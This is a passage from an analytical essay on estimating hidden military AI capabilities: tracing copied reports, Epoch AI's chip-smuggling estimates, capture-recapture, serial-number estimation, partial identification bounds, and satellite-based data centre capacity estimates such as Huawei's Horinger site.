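- if the claim is false, c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2⁵

With c at 50 per cent, the ratio between these is about 3.4, and the probability that the claim is true rises to only 27 per cent. Even with c at 10 per cent, when the analyst is fairly sure that the reports are independent, the ratio is about 6.4 and the probability rises to 42 per cent. Five independent sources would all report the same falsehood only about three times in 10,000, whereas a single source that the others copy would report it one time in five, so when all five report a false claim, copying is nearly always the reason.

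An analyst can test repeated reports by tracing each one to the first person, document or image with direct access to the facts, then counting those origins. For the rogue drone, The Guardian, DroneXL, 98.7 The River, PC Gamer and DP Tribune's *US military AI drone simulation kills operator* count as one origin because they all lead to the same talk, and the speaker had not seen a test. The stories about the robot soldier lead mostly to one television film and one company spokesman. Song's opinion adds a useful interpretation of the film but no new first-hand evidence about the robot. The reports on Israel's Lavender system in +972 Magazine and the Guardian rested on the same six officers, so the analyst has to weigh those six accounts, however many outlets quoted them.

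Official endorsements need the same treatment. The representatives of all eight American intelligence organisations that took part in the 1956 bomber estimate agreed to it. But, as Garthoff explains, the other organisations had at first accepted the Air Force's projections, so on this point the eight agreements were little stronger evidence than one would have been.

Copied reports often share a distinctive phrase or the same mistake. Differences between reports are weaker evidence that they are independent, because stories change in retelling. In the account of the 1955 fly-past at Arms Control Wonk, the Soviet air force flew ten aircraft of both types past the stand six times, whereas the CIA history describes ten Bisons that looked like 20. The CIA history places them at Aviation Day on one page and at May Day on the next, and it cites a book by the historian Lawrence Freedman for the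 claim that these ten were the whole fleet. Two versions with different numbers may still come from the same source, which is a reason to keep the "apparently" in the story of the ruse.

### When the origin is anonymous

Some reports identify their source only as "a defence official". If two newspapers each quote one, the analyst usually can't tell whether they spoke to the same person. In the example above, the claim is 25 per cent likely if they did and 50 per cent likely if they didn't. It is safer to count the two officials as one source until there is evidence that they are different people, such as different jobs, details that only one of them could know, or a statement by the second newspaper that it found its own source.

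The next question is what the anonymous source could have seen. A reporter who says an officer used the system vouches for more than one who cites "people familiar with the matter". A document that a newspaper has examined is a source in its own right, though the newspaper still has to judge whether it is genuine. A claim attributed only with the word "reportedly" should barely change a reader's estimate of whether it is true.

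The analyst should also consider why the person spoke anonymously. Some sources risk prosecution by talking, while others are officials whose superiors asked them to brief the press. An official's briefing of this kind is a staged disclosure, and the analyst should correct for the motive behind it, as with any other display.

A reader can do little to check the UN report's sentence about the Kargu-2, because the report cites no source for it. For the background to that part of the war, the report lists "confidential military sources" alongside published studies and social media commentary, without saying which side the military sources were on. If they were on Haftar's side, they had a reason to describe the weapons that beat them as unstoppable.

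An anonymous claim becomes much more useful if it predicts something outsiders can check without relying on the person who made it. If an unnamed officer says a brigade has started using a new targeting system, there should eventually be a contract to maintain it or a course to train its operators. A notice of either, from an office that had no part in the story, is a second source.

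## Estimating what was missed from what was found

Tracing reports to their origins shows how well established each known case is. To estimate a total, an analyst also has to guess how many cases nobody reported, and the simplest way to do that is a division:

total = known amount ÷ detection rate

An analyst who knows of 20 secret projects and believes that one in four becomes public will estimate a total of 80. If the analyst believes that one in two becomes public, the estimate is 40. The analyst can't tell which rate is right from the 20 known projects alone, because the list would be the same whether 20 or 60 others were still secret.

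The most fully worked public example in AI is estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been taking Nvidia's there. Most of the buyers are probably companies, so the number of smuggled chips is weak evidence about any one secret programme. But estimating that number also requires inferring what was missed from what was found, and the people who have tried have published their assumptions.

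### From 282,000 alleged to 660,000 estimated

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Nvidia's newer B200 counts as roughly 2.5.

Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, covering 12 cases and about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, Supermicro with 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed with 111,000, make up 89 per cent of the total, so the total depends heavily on the details of those two cases.

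According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors accuse a senior executive at the American server maker Supermicro and two other people of steering $2.5 billion of server orders through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth, a fifth of the orders, reached China, but also that most of the servers went there. Epoch therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that reached China.

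Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may be somewhere Nvidia didn't look. Megaspeed denies supplying Chinese customers illegally. Epoch assumes that between zero and 50,000 of the chips reached China. The inventory may also be an overcount, since the FBI says the accused in the Supermicro case staged bogus equipment to pass audits.

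Epoch also assumes that about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals.

A reader can approximate the result by hand. Adding three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest gives about 191,000 H100e, and 80 per cent of that is about 153,000. The next table divides both the raw and the discounted figure by different detection rates. This is cruder than Epoch's simulation because it fixes every other input at a single value.

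| Detection rate | Total from all allegations (282,000) | Total after rough discounts (153,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch's simulation of this side gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The right-hand column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million when only the detection rate changes. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which Epoch had to guess.

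### Where the 25 per cent comes from

The text of Epoch's report gives a median detection rate of 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. A footnote gives a median of 24.5 per cent and a range of 10 to 60 per cent. The discrepancy matters only at the low end of the estimate, as the table shows.

Epoch's reference points were tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It considers these closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, partly because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That is a fair point, and the Supermicro indictment did go back over two years of orders.

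The comparison is imperfect because a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much its ordinary checks miss, while nobody can inspect a random sample of server racks in China. There is also reason to expect a lower detection rate for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), count only six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

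A detection rate also applies only to the search method it was measured for. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, looked for smuggled chips in trade data and Chinese government records. It found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The shipments come to about half of one per cent of the Supermicro orders alone. An analyst who had only these records and divided their value by a detection rate of 25 per cent would underestimate even the publicly known total by a factor of at least 50. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of smuggling.

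The detection rate also changes over time. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a simulation whose median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e smuggled after the Supermicro case became public, although no more chips had crossed the border in the meantime. A new case can mean that the total is larger than previously thought, or that investigators have found more of the same total. An analyst who keeps the detection rate fixed assumes that only the total has changed. Adding Supermicro to Epoch's list doubled the known amount from 141,000 to 282,000 H100e, so a fixed rate of 25 per cent would also have doubled the estimated total.

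Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* summarises an investigation by The Information, which alleged in the autumn of 2026 that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 chips into China, more than Epoch's whole list. Reuters could not verify the allegation. Part of it may duplicate the Megaspeed entry, although Epoch's missing chips are mostly newer models than the ones The Information named. If the allegation were true and involved only chips that Epoch had not counted, all moved before 2026, the known amount would rise to about 520,000 H100e, or 79 per cent of Epoch's final estimate of 660,000. Either investigators would have found nearly everything or, more likely, the estimate would be too low, since 79 per cent is at the very top of the range that Epoch considered plausible.

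Adding up every large number in the news would be a mistake. Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Reuters investigation, reports Megaspeed agreements worth $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly three times the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed is known to have imported, but it includes rented computing power, loans and advance payments, and Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went through. The documents do not show that any of the equipment reached China.

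### Counting dealers instead of leaks

Epoch's other estimate is based on dealers inside China, who can legally resell the chips and advertise for customers. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips.

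Epoch took its ranges for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, who estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

Grunewald and Fist estimated from news reports that dealers sold about 200 chips a year on average, then used that average as the bottom of their range for sales per dealer. Seventy-five dealers selling 200 chips each make only 15,000, so about seven-eighths of the 120,000 depends on unreported sales. They set the range higher because reporters had come across single orders of 2,000 chips and more, and a professional smuggler could have avoided the press altogether. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and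 75 for single cards. Where dealers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implies nearly 100,000 chips on offer in December 2024. Some of the listings were probably fake, as Grunewald and Fist say, and several dealers may have been advertising the same stock.

Epoch widened the range of dealers for 2025 and allowed for much larger sales in the months when Washington had also banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It then raised the result, because it thinks only about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. The median on this side is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

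Finally, Epoch averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on indictments. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's computing power, and the 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The lower end of that interval is higher than the lower end of either simulation's interval because, after averaging, a very low total requires both simulations to come out low at once. That rarely happens if their errors are unrelated, but some of the errors are surely related. Both simulations rely on much of the same journalism and share five cases, and some of the Supermicro servers may be among the billion dollars' worth of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in spring 2025. Judging from the published intervals, the chance that the total was below 300,000 is roughly one in five in the indictment simulation, about one in ten in the dealer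 simulation, and about one in twenty after averaging. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeded 300,000, which is a stronger claim than either simulation supports alone.

### Estimates that agree because they share inputs

Epoch compared its results with the two earlier estimates. The brackets hold 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e to the end of 2025 |
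|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses Grunewald and Fist | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch describes the estimates as fairly close, but they largely share one origin, as copied news reports do. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist and modelled its 2025 simulation on theirs. Epoch's dealer estimate also uses Grunewald and Fist's ranges, and all three draw on the same newspaper investigations.

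The estimates also agree partly because they use different units. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 adds 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025, and it counts every chip from 2024 as a full H100. Epoch converts the CNAS figure for 2024 to 103,000 H100e, because Grunewald and Fist assumed that a third of the chips were older and weaker. With that conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000, which is further from Epoch's.

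Earlier estimates of chip smuggling give little reason for confidence. In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. In a 2025 paper, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000. In that paper they also gave only a one in five chance to large orders placed directly with server makers through front companies posing as cloud providers. Epoch's two biggest cases look a lot like such orders.

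A less dependent check comes from ChinaTalk, which published two estimates of all the computing power available to China, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of Chinese AI models. The two writers compared notes only at the end, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Their agreement is much better evidence for the total, but it does little to confirm the smuggling figure, because smuggled chips are only a sixth of the total. If the smuggling figure were half or twice as large, the supply estimate would be about 2.6 or 3.3 million, still close to the demand estimate.

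Customs records provide a check that is independent of press reports and prosecutions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises a September 2026 analysis, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e if the servers were valued like the Supermicro servers. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because countries record goods in transit differently. Still, the gap covers only one route, so a total below 200,000 H100e is hard to believe.

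Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that on 30 April, the day after the smuggling report came out, Epoch added the report's estimates to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Using those data to confirm the estimates would now be circular.

### Two lists that overlap

All of these totals depend on an assumed detection rate or volume of unseen sales. With two separately made lists of the same things, an analyst can instead estimate the detection rate from how much the lists overlap. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

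Suppose one researcher finds 40 military AI projects through contracts, another finds 30 through job advertisements, and 12 projects are on both lists. The job advertisements picked up 12 of the 40 projects already known from contracts, which is 30 per cent. If they picked up 30 per cent of all projects, then the 30 they found are 30 per cent of 100. In general:

total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

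The two lists together name 58 different projects, which leaves 42 missing from the estimated total of 100. Because only 12 projects appear on both lists, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 75 to 145 for the total.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a project no more likely to be on the other. This is usually false for secret programmes. Suppose there are 100 projects, of which 50 are conspicuous and 50 are so well hidden that neither researcher could find them. The contracts reveal 40 of the conspicuous ones and the advertisements 30, with 24 on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which includes all the conspicuous projects but none of the hidden ones. The estimate is also too low when the lists overlap because one researcher read the other's work.

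Epoch's tables show how far off the formula's estimate can be. Epoch lists 12 cases of chips leaving the supply chain and six resale cases with chip counts, and five cases are on both lists. The formula would give 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 smuggling cases in all, 13 of which were already known. Epoch rightly doesn't make this estimate. The five cases are on both lists because the same news investigations described how a broker got the chips and how he sold them.

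The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers only the army and the other mostly the navy, the total will be too high because the lists will share few projects. Missed matches also raise the estimate. A researcher might not notice that "Project Falcon" in a contract is "the image analysis team" in an advertisement, and finding only 6 of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 200. Comparisons of lists of deaths in Iraq had the same problem. With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of the dependence between them, but they still can't count cases that had no chance of appearing on any list.

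The method could work for things that have a name or an address and leave different kinds of traces. For military data centres, it could compare a list from satellite images with one from tender documents. For companies that sell AI to China's armed forces, it could compare a list from award notices with one of exhibitors at arms fairs. Firms that bid publicly are probably also more likely to exhibit, so this estimate would be a cautious minimum. The method would not work for secret projects known only from the press, because every list would come from the same few reporters.

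### Serial numbers

During the Second World War the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany was building. Statisticians noticed that captured tanks carried serial numbers, and that the numbers on the gearboxes in particular ran in unbroken sequences. If a factory numbers its output from 1 upwards, and the captured items are a random sample, the estimate is:

N = m + m/k − 1

The estimated total is N = m + m/k − 1, where m is the highest number seen and k is how many items have been seen. If five captured tanks carry the numbers 23, 61, 78, 112 and 140, then N = 140 + 28 − 1 = 167. The formula works because the unseen numbers below 140 fall into five gaps, averaging 27 each, and the gap above the highest number should on average be about as long as the others. There must be at least 140 tanks, and if there were more than about 250, five tanks captured at random would all have numbers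 of 140 or lower less than one time in twenty.

After the war, two economists who had worked on the problem, Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, compared the estimates of monthly production with German records.

| Month | From serial numbers | From other intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

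The serial-number estimate of German tank production for June 1940 was nearly 40 per cent too high, and the other two were within 10 per cent. The conventional estimates were between four and eight times too high. The serial-number estimates were more accurate partly because German officials did not choose which tanks the Allies captured, and the factories had numbered the parts for their own convenience.

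AI chips and servers have serial numbers too, and reporters recently used one to identify a smuggled server rack. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story, describes how a Chinese firm pledged the rack as security for a loan and gave its serial number in the paperwork. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, containing 72 restricted Nvidia chips. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte then traced the rack to a customer in Malaysia, which had legally received it as a sample in late 2025.

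The number identified the rack and the start of its route, but it can't be used to estimate how many such racks are in China. Gigabyte presumably numbers its racks in one sequence for all customers, so the highest number found in Shanghai would be evidence of how many racks Gigabyte had made worldwide, even if only one had been smuggled.

To apply this method to a secret programme, an analyst needs numbers that the programme assigned, such as the inventory labels on a cluster's racks in a leaked photograph or the reference numbers on a military laboratory's contracts. If the laboratory numbers its contracts from 1 each year and publishes only five, with the same numbers as the tanks above, it has probably signed about 167. This method can tolerate more secrecy than the others. Even if the laboratory publishes only its most routine contracts, the estimate will be sound as long as those contracts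 are spread evenly through the year. If the laboratory stops publishing in June, the estimate will cover only the first half of the year.

Neighbouring racks tend to carry neighbouring numbers, so a photograph of adjacent racks is not a random sample. Five racks numbered 136 to 140 show little more than that there are at least 140. Smugglers can also swap labels, and an organisation may skip numbers or start a new series at 1,000.

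Neither method works for abilities that leave no physical trace. An agency can copy a model's weights without numbering the copies, and improvements in training methods don't come in countable units. Even with contracts, a laboratory that suspects outsiders are counting can easily protect itself by assigning its reference numbers at random.

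## Lower and upper limits on a hidden capability

Dividing by a detection rate, comparing two lists and reading serial numbers all depend on an assumption about the cases nobody has seen. An analyst who makes no such assumption gets a range instead of a single number, and the range may be too wide to be useful.

The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach in 1989, and economists now call it partial identification. The statistics textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the data fit more than one value of it. According to the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), researchers had traditionally treated questions as answerable either exactly or not at all.

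### When half the projects are hidden

Suppose that half of a government's AI projects are public and that 10 per cent of the public ones concern targeting. Let h be the share of targeting projects among the hidden ones. Then:

true share = (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × h)

Outsiders don't know h, the share of hidden projects that concern targeting, so it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The true share across all projects is therefore between 5 per cent, if no hidden project concerns targeting, and 55 per cent, if they all do.

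The range is 50 points wide because half of the projects are hidden. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general rule that the width equals the missing share. Studying the public half more closely doesn't narrow the range, whereas sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

In the earlier example of an invented government, the public knew of 14 projects out of 100, and 10 of those 14 were for targeting. Assuming that the other 86 were similar gave an estimate of 71 per cent for targeting, when the true share was 20 per cent. The method assumes nothing about the other 86 and gives a range of 10 to 96 per cent, which contains the true share but is too wide to be very informative.

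In real cases, the limits can be even wider. GAO's auditors chose four activities from the Pentagon's list of more than 200, and two of those four help soldiers find targets. If we know only about those four, the share of the list that concerns targeting could be anywhere from about 1 to about 99 per cent. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case ranges like these in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, then gave them up because they were so often too wide.

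Most analysts will therefore want to add an assumption. The table shows how several assumptions would change the range of 5 to 55 per cent.

| Assumption about the hidden half | True share | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–55% | None |
| Targeting is at most three times as common as in the public half | 5–20% | "Three times" is a guess |
| Targeting is no more common than in the public half, because leakers favour weapons | 5–10% | Governments may hide weapons more carefully |
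| Targeting is at least as common as in the public half, because governments hide weapons more carefully | 10–55% | Leakers favour weapons |
| The two halves are alike | 10% | Officials choose what to hide |

Manski called the trade-off the principle of decreasing credibility. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes it as "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The two middle assumptions about leakers and governments are both reasonable, but they move the range in opposite directions. An analyst who publishes only the last row relies on the strongest assumption, usually without mentioning it.

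Even the first row depends on an estimate that half of the projects are public. If the public share could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, the range widens to between 3 and 73 per cent.

### Lower limits from what an army shows or could obtain

The same reasoning applies to a system's capability or a programme's size. A lower limit is the least that is consistent with the evidence, and an upper limit is the most. One good example of what an army can do is enough to set a lower limit, and facts that come out later can only raise it. To set an upper limit, the analyst has to account for everything, and one missed building can make the limit wrong.

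A demonstration provides the simplest lower limit. *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Military Times, 2026) reports that an institution under the PLA tested drone swarms in January 2026, and that state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones. That is more than twice the 80 aircraft in the PLA's earlier request for bids. Taken at face value, the film sets a lower limit of about 200 drones per operator in a test. It provides little evidence about control over long distances or under jamming. Because the display was staged, even this lower limit assumes that the drones were flying themselves under the soldier's supervision, not following a fixed script.

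A second kind of lower limit comes from what an army could buy or download. The Chinese company Moonshot released its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published the weights (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Any army with enough suitable chips can now run the model on its own network without signing a contract. Kimi K3's hacking ability is therefore a reasonable lower limit on what any well-equipped state could have. American and British government testers found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models. The limit will rise with the next good public release, even if the state's own programme achieves nothing.

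A model that a state can obtain is best treated as a lower limit on what the state could field within a year or so if it wanted to. An army that could download a model may not have done so, or may have downloaded it and used it badly. Even replacing one commercial supplier on its classified networks took the Pentagon months.

### The Zhousidun dataset

A study of Chinese images of American warships shows how easily people can mistake a lower limit of this kind for a measurement. In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found 608 pictures on Roboflow, a site for sharing data to train image-recognition models. The collection was called Zhousidun, or "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Somebody had drawn boxes around the radars and missile launchers on the ships, mostly American destroyers of the Arleigh Burke class. The account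 name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, and the researchers think whoever posted the set probably did so by accident.

In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv8, a common object-detection model, on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the other 51. Its mean average precision was 0.926, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a model scores high only if it finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. That would be good enough for many targeting jobs.

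Those test pictures came from the same web pages as the training pictures, so the researchers also built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer on a moderately rough sea and took images from all around and above it. The model's score fell to 0.45. It found 26 per cent of the radars and launchers, although 87 per cent of the things it marked were correct. It found 18 per cent of them and scored 0.34 on images from angles like a satellite's.

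None of these figures measures a PLA system. Gupta and colleagues say that the collector could have been a university researcher, a naval scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress an employer. The pictures came from news outlets, military websites and Google Earth rather than the Chinese navy's cameras. The Berkeley team chose the detection model, YOLO, arguing that no state is likely to have better models than the public ones. That may have been true of ship detectors in 2024, but the study also reports that a newer type of model beats YOLO by at least 17 per cent on nearly all the popular tests. YOLO can run on a small drone, but that advantage doesn't matter to a navy that processes its images on shore. Some of the fall in the score may also come from the team's use of simulated images.

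The scores are therefore a rough guide to what a competent student could have built in 2024 from 608 pictures, which is a lower limit on what anyone, including the PLA, could have obtained. They set no upper limit, because the PLA can photograph American destroyers itself, and Gupta and colleagues expect that adding a few real images would make the weak model powerful. They also think no military is likely to field the weak model. Their conclusion that this kind of analysis could be a useful predictor of China's machine-learning arsenal goes well beyond what the results support.

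### From cooling fans to chips

Upper limits usually come from inputs, because training a model requires chips and a building that can cool them. Epoch AI has done the most detailed public work on this, mapping AI data centres and publishing its method.

Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and other databases, then buy satellite pictures. They look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and, above all, cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand around the building or on its roof, where they are visible in satellite pictures.

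For example, one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, based on the relationship between size and capacity in its specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The water flow in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same figure.

Computers produce most of the heat in a data centre, and power supplies and lighting produce the rest. The power available to computers, or IT power, is therefore:

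IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch assumes that for a company like Google, the whole site draws at most 1.2 times as much power as its computers. The heat that the towers remove must fall between the computers' power and the site's total power, which puts IT power for the Omaha building between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

The next formula converts power into chips:

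number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. For servers not built around Nvidia's chips, Epoch multiplies the two into a single factor of 1.74. If each chip in Omaha were rated at a hypothetical 1,000 watts, the building could power about 100,000 to 121,000 of them. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an Nvidia H100 gives the result in H100e.

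The weakest step is often identifying the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. When the company has not disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from estimates of who had bought which chips about three months earlier.

### How far the method can be wrong

Epoch's cooling estimates were almost perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Its analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the other errors are split evenly between too high and too low, the true figure will be more than 1.4 times the estimate about one time in ten, so an analyst who wants an upper limit should raise the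 estimate accordingly.

The largest published mistake concerned Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers there for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The true figure was lower, so 1.5 gigawatts was a poor estimate but still a valid upper limit.

Underestimating capacity is a more serious error. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, and one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Someone who counted fans there would get a figure that is far too low and might call it an upper limit. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could copy this design, although Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips use more power.

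According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts also have trouble finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look like any other large shed and smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings. Satellites are most useful, according to the report, for following construction. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said that its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but images from late August 2025 show part of the main building still without its frame. Satellites give their most reliable upper limit when a hall has no roof yet, because its computing capacity is then zero.

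### The computing power that nobody has mapped

Epoch also estimates how much of the world's AI computing power its map covers by comparing the map with its figures for all AI chips ever sold. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. That leaves about 54 per cent unmapped, and plausibly anywhere from 21 to 70 per cent.

That 54 per cent is only an upper limit on hidden work, because the map leaves out plenty of computing power that nobody is hiding. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024. It says that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could add up to a great deal. Some chips are presumably in warehouses or waiting for a building.

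The map's history supports this reading. In November 2025 its coverage was only 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The unmapped share fell from 85 to 54 per cent in 13 months because Epoch had looked harder, not because secret programmes had shrunk. The largest sites on the map all belong to companies.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is more than 24 gigawatts at over 1,000 sites, for all kinds of computing. When outsiders are this unsure about ordinary data centres, the absence of one from public counts gives little reason to suspect secrecy.

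Partial identification gives a range for the share of the world's AI computing power used for secret government work. If none of the mapped sites does such work, the range is 0 to 54 per cent, or 0 to 70 per cent at the low end of the interval for coverage. But Epoch often can't tell who is using a site it has mapped, and the Pentagon buys computing from the companies that own many of them. Without the assumption that mapped sites do no secret work, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, so the coverage figure alone doesn't narrow it.

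Ownership data tighten the upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Epoch estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A secret cluster that a state owns outright must be within the other 29 per cent, which also includes every other company's computing power. According to Epoch's customs and production data, about 10 per cent of all AI computing power since 2022 is in China, so a hidden cluster there can't be larger than that plus any smuggled chips. This limit holds even if the building is perfectly disguised, but it is far above any sensible guess because Chinese companies are using most of those chips.

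### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch applied the whole method to one of the largest AI data centres in China, which the chip designer Huawei is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found near-identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out. The west and south zones have four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

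The capacity of other equipment roughly supports the figure. The substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the work.

Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. One picture showed water vapour over a cooling tower, and another showed coloured ghost images around the fans, which indicates that they were turning. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

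SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world by computing power, which Epoch puts at 1,112,000 H100e. Horinger has 7 per cent of that computing power but 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power (170 megawatts against 946), because it uses Huawei's less efficient chips.

Epoch's 81,000 is a best estimate, so an upper limit should be higher. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes the racks are 76 per cent full, the reported average for the area. The next table removes the favourable assumptions one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

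| What the analyst assumes | H100e at Horinger | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for the three running buildings | 81,000 | 7% |
| The fourth building is running too | 104,000 | 9% |
| All the racks are full | 137,000 | 12% |
| The true power is 1.4 times the cooling estimate | 192,000 | 17% |
| The chips are new Nvidia models, with 2.5 times the computing per watt | 479,000 | 43% |

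The last row is far-fetched, since it would require a huge number of smuggled chips at the flagship site of a company that sells its own chips. A strict upper limit would also include any chips the northern buildings can cool. Even so, the claim that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 holds under every assumption in the table, so it is safer than the 7 per cent figure.

The comparison covers only one site. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese data centres that may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Chinese organisations also rent computing power abroad, about 1 million H100e this year out of a total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A map of buildings in China would not show this rented capacity, although an army would presumably hesitate to run secret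 work on a foreign company's machines.

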